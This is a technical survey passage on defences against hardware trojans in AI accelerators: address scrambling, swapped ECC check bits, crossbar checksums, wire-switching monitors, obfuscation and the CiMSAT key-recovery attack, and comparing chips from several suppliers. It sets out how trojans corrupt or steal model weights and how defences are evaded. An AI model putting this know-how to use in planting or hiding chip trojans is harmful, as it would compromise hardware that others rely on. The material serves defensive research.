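A trigger that counts memory accesses usually monitors one physical row, which the attacker's program has to access thousands of times. Address scrambling uses a secret key to convert each address in the program into a different physical one, so the attacker does not know which address leads to that row.

A key that never changes offers little protection, because the attacker can try every address. In the 4 MB memory described earlier, accessing every address 2,874 times takes only about two seconds.

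If the chip often changes the key that scrambles the addresses, accesses spread across all the rows. A capacitor trigger then loses its charge between accesses to its row. An RRAM trigger keeps its count, but the rows that reset the trojan receive about as many accesses as the row that activates it. Each key change requires the memory to move its contents, which takes time and wears out the cells. Scrambling fails if the trojan's designer connects the trigger to the address signal before the scrambling circuit.

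Scrambling can protect particular weights as well. *CloakLM* (2026) describes software for GPUs that loads a model's layers in random order, mainly to prevent theft of the weights. On an accelerator, a similar shuffle would make it harder for a payload to corrupt the biases, where a single wrong bit does the most damage. It would not stop a trojan that identifies weights by their values.

### Rearranging the check bits

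An error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits with each word, and the chip recalculates them when it reads the word. A trojan that alters the word can escape detection by altering the check bits to match. In 2022 the designers of the RRAM triggers proposed a switch that makes the right check bits harder to find. The switch either leaves the check bits of two neighbouring rows in place or swaps them, and a fuse sets it after fabrication.

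Suppose each row has four data bits and one check bit, which is 1 if the number of ones in the data is odd.

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1101 | 0101 |
| Correct check bit | 1 | 0 |
| Bit stored beside the row, usual arrangement | 1 | 0 |
| Bit stored beside the row, swapped arrangement | 0 | 1 |

A trojan changes row A's data to 0101 and flips the check bit beside it. In the usual arrangement, that bit belongs to row A and becomes 0, which is correct for 0101, so the chip detects no error. In the swapped arrangement, the flipped bit belongs to row B, and row A's check bit is beside row B and is still 1, so the chip detects errors in both rows.

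An attacker at the foundry who has to guess the setting is right half the time. If ten pairs of rows had independent switches, the chance of guessing all ten settings would be 1 in 1,024. In a 65-nanometre process, the switching circuit occupies about 27 square micrometres, three times the area of the largest RRAM trigger, and draws 97 nanowatts. A fixed swap in the wiring adds no area or power, but the foundry can see it in the layout.

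A more elaborate trojan could read the switch setting and adapt to it. The code also does not protect against a trojan that replaces weights after the chip has checked them. If too many bits are wrong to repair, the chip needs a clean copy of the weights.

In *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, Sapui (2026) uses nanosecond voltage glitches to corrupt data in real STT-MRAM, a magnetic memory, and proposes further measures to protect it. The chip can keep two copies of important data, check each write, and block writes when the supply voltage is abnormal. Checking each write would catch the trojan that raises the ground voltage, but a voltage monitor would be harder to tune, because the memory's own writes can raise the ground voltage further than the trojan needs to.

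### Checking a crossbar's sums

*Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (2024) describes how a crossbar can check its own arithmetic with extra columns, whose cells store the sum of the weights in each row. These columns receive the same inputs as the others, so their output should equal the total of the other outputs. An extra crossbar checks a group of crossbars in the same way, with each of its columns checking the columns in the same position across the group.

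Suppose crossbars A and B receive the same inputs, and a trojan changes one of A's results from 11 to 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Crossbar B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | | |
| Checksum | 10 | 14 | | |

The totals for crossbar A and column 2 are each 10 too low, so the chip can add 10 to the result in column 2 of crossbar A.

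Sorrentino and colleagues report that a design with two checksum blocks, for RRAM and ferroelectric transistors, recovered over 90% of the model's accuracy with a moderate increase in latency. In a crossbar with 128 columns of 4-bit weights, the sum of a row is at most 1,920, which fits into three 4-bit cells. The checksum therefore needs only 2.3% more columns, though the extra crossbar for each group takes up more space.

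Checksums should also expose the weight-stealing trojan, which silences all the converters except one. The silenced columns no longer contribute to the total, but the checksum column still includes their weights. The chip would have too many wrong results to correct and would have to stop.

Analogue sums never match exactly, so the chip has to tolerate small differences, and a small enough payload would go undetected. The checksum also has to come from the original weights, because if the chip calculated it after a trojan had replaced some of them, the sums would match. Some memristive chips compute with stored bits instead of currents. For these, *Efficient Error-Correcting-Code Mechanism for High-Throughput Memristive Processing-in-Memory* (2021) describes a separate memory that checks a function's inputs before the function runs.

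A chip can also test itself between tasks. Tsai, Ting and colleagues, in *Built-in Self-Test and Built-in Self-Repair Strategies Without Golden Signature*, use the distributive law to avoid storing test inputs or correct results. For example, if a column gives 10 for one input and 4 for another, it should give 14 for their sum. A trojan that added 5 to every result would fail this test, because the column would give 15, 9 and 19, and 15 + 9 is 24. But a column with a replaced weight would pass, because the distributive law holds for wrong weights too.

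These checks on sums don't catch a trojan that forces a spiking neuron to fire, because the fault comes after the sum. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a defence by Spyrou and colleagues that starts in training. Randomly switching off neurons teaches the network to depend less on any one of them. Extra circuits then detect faulty hidden neurons and help the network recover, while each output neuron has three copies that vote. Only 0.57% and 0.04% of the neurons in the two test networks need copies. The training adds no hardware, but the researchers tested the defence in software, so the hardware overhead of the complete circuit is uncertain.

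### Making weights harder to steal

A converter with fewer steps limits what the weight-stealing trojan can measure. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, lowering the converter's resolution by two bits protected about a third of the weights in ferroelectric transistors but hardly any in EpiRAM, so how well this defence works depends heavily on the type of memory.

The chip also loses precision. In the column worked through earlier, the converter gave different outputs for 2.5 and 2.3 microamperes. With two fewer bits, each step is 0.4 microamperes wide, and a converter that rounds to the nearest step outputs 6 for both. Some networks would tolerate this, but others would lose accuracy or need retraining.

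Layout masking instead disguises the circuit, which makes it harder for someone in the supply chain to find and modify the converters. Sorrentino and colleagues estimate that it increases power and area by about 10%. The trojan takes up less than 0.5% of the chip, so the defence could need 20 times as much area as the attack.

A designer can also try to hide the information that power consumption reveals. Sorrentino and colleagues' survey reports the overheads of four such defences, all from simulation.

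| Defence | Extra area | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| Ferroelectric memory, writes in several steps | Almost none | 0.2% |
| Ferroelectric memory, balanced split arrays | 0.6% | 7.1% |
| Computing in digital SRAM, cheaper design | 44% | 89.8% |
| Computing in digital SRAM, costlier design | 214% | 356% |

The two low-overhead defences hide what the memory writes, but the trojan steals weights while the chip is reading them. Protecting the computation itself adds far more overhead and would cancel much of the energy saving that motivates computing in memory.

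### Monitoring quiet wires

The A2 trigger fires when a normally quiet wire switches rapidly. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor, R2D2, that counts how often such a wire switches during a fixed number of clock cycles. If the count reaches a threshold, the monitor interrupts the processor, which can check whether a program has gained privileges it should not have.

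The count restarts in every window, so an attack that falls across two windows may stay below the threshold in both. If the trojan needs n switches and the threshold is A, Hou and colleagues give the chance of detection as

0 if n ≤ A, n/A − 1 if n is between A and 2A, and 1 if n ≥ 2A

With a threshold of 64, the monitor would always detect a trigger that needs 128 switches and would have a 50% chance of detecting one that needs 96. But the smaller trigger on the original A2 chip needed only 7.4 cycles on average, so the threshold would have to be 3. Harmless activity could then cause frequent false alarms, although the processor can resume after a quick check.

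Hou and colleagues built a 130-nanometre chip with R2D2 and a trojan like A2. The monitor raised the alarm when a test program made the guarded wire switch rapidly. The monitor occupied only 0.0037% of the chip, but it guarded a single wire. Several wires can share a monitor to limit the area needed to guard more of them. Hou and colleagues also suggest choosing the guarded wires after fabrication, so that the foundry does not know which ones to avoid.

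The formula assumes that the attack fits into two windows, so R2D2 is poorly suited to an RRAM trigger whose accesses can be days apart. A monitor for such a trigger would need a permanent count for each address. Counting to 2,874 takes 12 bits, so the counters for 65,536 addresses would take up 96 KB, or 2.3% of the 4 MB memory. However, normal inference also reads each weight repeatedly, so every count would eventually reach the threshold.

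A better approach is to check memory reads against the accelerator's fixed schedule. The designer knows how many times the chip should read each address per image, so the monitor could raise an alarm whenever the count differs. This would detect a malicious program that makes extra accesses, but not a trigger that counts particular activation values during normal inference.

### Error codes for instructions and weights

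A trojan can also make a processor run the wrong program. Palumbo and Salvador (2025), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules*, placed a checker between a RISC-V processor and its instruction memory. When someone installs a program, the checker calculates and stores check bits for its instructions and their addresses. It recalculates the bits whenever the processor fetches an instruction and raises an alarm if they differ from the stored ones.

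The checker added 72 lookup tables and 24 flip-flops to an FPGA design, less than 0.5% of each, and did not slow the processor. Palumbo and Salvador state that it detected every attack, but their final results table shows that it missed an average of 0.166% of altered instructions. It can also miss a trojan that makes the processor repeat a legitimate instruction or fetch one at the wrong time. The defence assumes that the attacker supplied a circuit block and that the design team and foundry are honest, since either could disable the checker.

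An accelerator would need check bits for its weights. The module uses 6 bits for a 32-bit word and another 4 for each of the word's four bytes, 22 in total. Storing these for every word would add 69% to the weight memory. Because the accelerator reads its weights in a fixed order, it could instead calculate one check value for each layer and compare it when the layer ends.

The checker would have to sit directly in front of the arithmetic units, or a trojan could replace weights after the check. It would also need a secret key, because otherwise an attacker who knew the code could choose replacement weights that give the same check value.

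### Hiding the design from the foundry

A foundry employee who cannot work out what a circuit does will find it harder to choose a target. In split fabrication, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest metal layers, and a trusted facility adds the remaining wires. The first foundry never sees all the connections, but the customer must pay for a second facility and align the layers from the two sites.

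*SCRAMBLE* (Rangarajan, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) proposes applying this idea to eNVM by stacking a layer of memristors on top of the digital logic. The memristors hold the weights and the settings that determine which function each neuron applies to its sum. The logic layer therefore reveals neither the model nor its exact behaviour, and a different facility could make the memristor layer.

For a 16 × 16 multiplication array, Rangarajan and colleagues compared their design with Neurocube, an accelerator with stacked DRAM.

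| | Process | Power | Delay | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurocube | 28 nm | 15.6 mW | 3.33 ns | 0.194 mm² |
| SCRAMBLE | 22 nm | 10.1 mW | 52.1 ns | 0.033 mm² |

SCRAMBLE is nearly 16 times slower, mainly because its memristors take longer to read. It uses less power and area, partly because of the newer process. These figures come from design software, not from a finished chip.

The security test consisted of filling the memristors with random values 1,000 times for each array size. About 30 to 60% of the output bits were wrong, which shows that guessing does not work but is little evidence of how a more systematic attack would perform. Hiding the weights would defeat a trojan with hard-coded activation values, but not one that silences converters or changes final scores, because neither of those attacks depends on the weights being known.

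### Obfuscation and the CiMSAT attack

Other designs scramble the computation with a key. For example, the chip can store a crossbar's rows in a secret order and use the key to send each input to the right row, so an attacker who copies the cells without the key gets a useless network.

The usual attack on such schemes is the SAT attack, named after Boolean satisfiability, the logic problem it solves. *A Neural Network-based SAT-Resilient Obfuscation Towards Enhanced Logic Locking* (2022) explains that the attacker needs the netlist and a working chip. A program finds an input for which the possible keys give different outputs, tries it on the chip and rules out the keys that gave the wrong output, repeating this until only correct keys remain. The original attack from 2015 broke six locking schemes.

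An attacker who knows the stored weights can find the key that sets the order of 16 rows in 15 tests, provided every row is different. Each test activates one input and reveals which row it reaches. The large number of possible keys, about 21 trillion for 16 rows, does not prevent this.

*Spin-Orbit Torque Devices for Hardware Security* (2019) shows that a conventional SAT attack often fails on a circuit that makes random errors, because one wrong output can rule out the correct key. CiMSAT, an attack from 2024, avoids this problem on crossbars by tolerating deviations in their analogue results. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, its developers tested it on 176 configurations of 14 obfuscation techniques for computing in memory. It undid 90% of the configurations within 1,000 seconds and 98% within about a day. The recovered models were again highly accurate on handwritten digits and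 small colour photographs.

This is strong evidence against using a fixed key to protect weights after a chip goes on sale, but weaker evidence against using obfuscation to defend against trojans. A foundry has to insert the trojan before making the chips, when it may not yet have a working chip with the key to test. Obfuscation could therefore protect the first batch, but not later ones if the foundry can change the masks.

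One possible defense is to change the key before the attack succeeds, as *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) suggested for ordinary logic. If a crossbar had to rewrite its cells for every new key, changing the key every 15 minutes would mean writing each cell about 35,000 times a year. At that rate, cells that survive a million writes would last 28 years, and those that survive 100,000 would last less than three. Since CiMSAT may break weak schemes in far less than 1,000 seconds, some chips would need to change keys even more often.

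More recent proposals leave the question open. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) combines a keyed permutation with extra columns that carry a watermark to prove ownership. In simulations, this adds less than 10% to area, delay and power, but the abstract gives no result against CiMSAT. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) derives keys from the physical differences between chips. Accuracy falls below 15% without the key, but this doesn't show that the key is hard to find.

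*ARMOR-IMC* (2026) describes moving important weights away from unreliable parts of a crossbar and warns that a fixed arrangement makes power analysis easier. The same method might also move weights away from cells that a trojan damages. For digital logic, *A TRAP for SAT* proposes circuits whose function depends on the settings of individual transistors. A standard SAT attack works with logic gates, so it does not apply directly to these circuits. However, this design would not protect the analogue part of a crossbar.

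### Chips from different suppliers

An owner who trusts no single supplier can run the same model on chips from two suppliers and compare the results. This could reveal any payload that changes the output, whatever its trigger, unless both chips contain trojans that give the same wrong answer. A mismatch between two chips shows only that something is wrong, but adding a third lets the owner use the majority result when one chip is faulty. Comparing chips this way requires two or three times the hardware and energy, plus a trusted circuit to compare the results.

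The chips also have to be independent. Two brands may come from the same foundry or contain the same licensed memory controller, and a compromised compiler could affect both. Different designs can also disagree when neither has a trojan, for reasons such as rounding or, in a crossbar, drift. If they gave different labels to 1% of images, a camera processing 30 images a second would cause 1,080 alarms an hour. The owner could ignore disagreements when the top scores are close, but would then miss a trojan that changed the answer only in those cases.

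Checking a random sample of results on a slower, trusted processor takes less computation than checking them all. If the owner checks 1% of the images, a trojan that permanently corrupts every result will almost certainly be exposed within a minute. But a trojan that changes the answer for a single image has a 99% chance of going unnoticed, and the attacker may care only about that image. Hou and colleagues also describe having an untrusted chip prove its results mathematically to a trusted one, but they consider this to require too much computation.

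Comparing outputs from two suppliers' chips does not protect the model from theft, because a trojan can leak weights through the power supply without changing any output. Using a second supplier also gives attackers another chip from which to steal the same model.
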